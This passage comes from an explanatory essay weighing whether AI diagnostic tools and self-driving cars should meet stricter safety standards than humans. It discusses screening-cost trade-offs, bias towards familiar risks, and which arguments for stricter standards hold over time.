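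Their argument about cost is more controversial. In an invented example, a screening programme has $1 million, and one person in 100 has the disease. Doctors cost $50 a scan and find 90% of cases, so they can screen 20,000 people and find 180 of the 200 cases. An AI costs $10 a scan and finds 80%, so it can screen 100,000 people and find 800 of the 1,000 cases. The AI misses 20 more cases than the doctors among the first 20,000 people but finds 640 among the 80,000 whom the doctors could not have screened.

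Those 20 people could fairly complain that the hospital lowered their chances to help strangers. Mainz and colleagues accept that such trades have limits. They suggest that it may be wrong to let more cancers go undetected to improve the treatment of broken ankles, however many ankles there are. The argument also holds only if the savings go towards better care, not if a company keeps them as profit.

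Mainz and colleagues compare the AI with the best human who is reasonably available, not the best in the world. If a patient can't get an appointment for three months, there may be no such human.

### Is it a bias towards familiar risks?

If self-driving cars had done all the driving in the United States for a century and killed 8,000 people a year, almost nobody would agree to let people drive instead and raise deaths to 40,000 a year. Yet many people are reluctant to make the opposite change, which suggests that part of their reluctance is attachment to the risk they already know. The South Korean students' greater fear of a much safer self-driving taxi also suggests this.

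Some caution about new things is reasonable. A century of crash records shows roughly what human drivers will do next year, and no new machine has a comparable record. But this is the same argument about uncertain measurement, and it weakens as evidence accumulates. If people still demand more from a machine once its record is long, its risks are fairly shared and its maker is liable, a likely explanation is that they fear the unfamiliar. A regulator may have to take that fear into account to avoid a backlash, but it isn't evidence that the machine is dangerous.

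### Which arguments last

Scale supports a permanently stricter standard, but not a fixed multiple of human safety. As long as one improvement can make millions of decisions safer, the maker should keep paying for cheap improvements even after its machine is safer than humans. Shared errors also justify a permanently stricter standard where one flaw could disable a whole fleet or defeat every backup, because better average performance doesn't remove that danger.

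Uncertain measurement and unfamiliar errors justify a stricter standard for machines, but only temporarily. The gap between the machine and human standards should narrow as the machine's track record grows and the people who check its work learn what to look for, and widen again after a major change to the software.

The strength of the other arguments depends on how the machine is used. Imposed risk matters much more for a robotaxi that drives past pedestrians than for an app whose only user has chosen it. Accountability matters most where the law leaves victims with nobody to sue. Speed can justify a less accurate machine in an emergency ward, as can low cost in a clinic that can't afford enough doctors. Prescription software that makes slightly more mistakes than a doctor may still leave patients better off in a remote town with no doctor, but patients who can see a doctor the next day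 have little reason to accept it.
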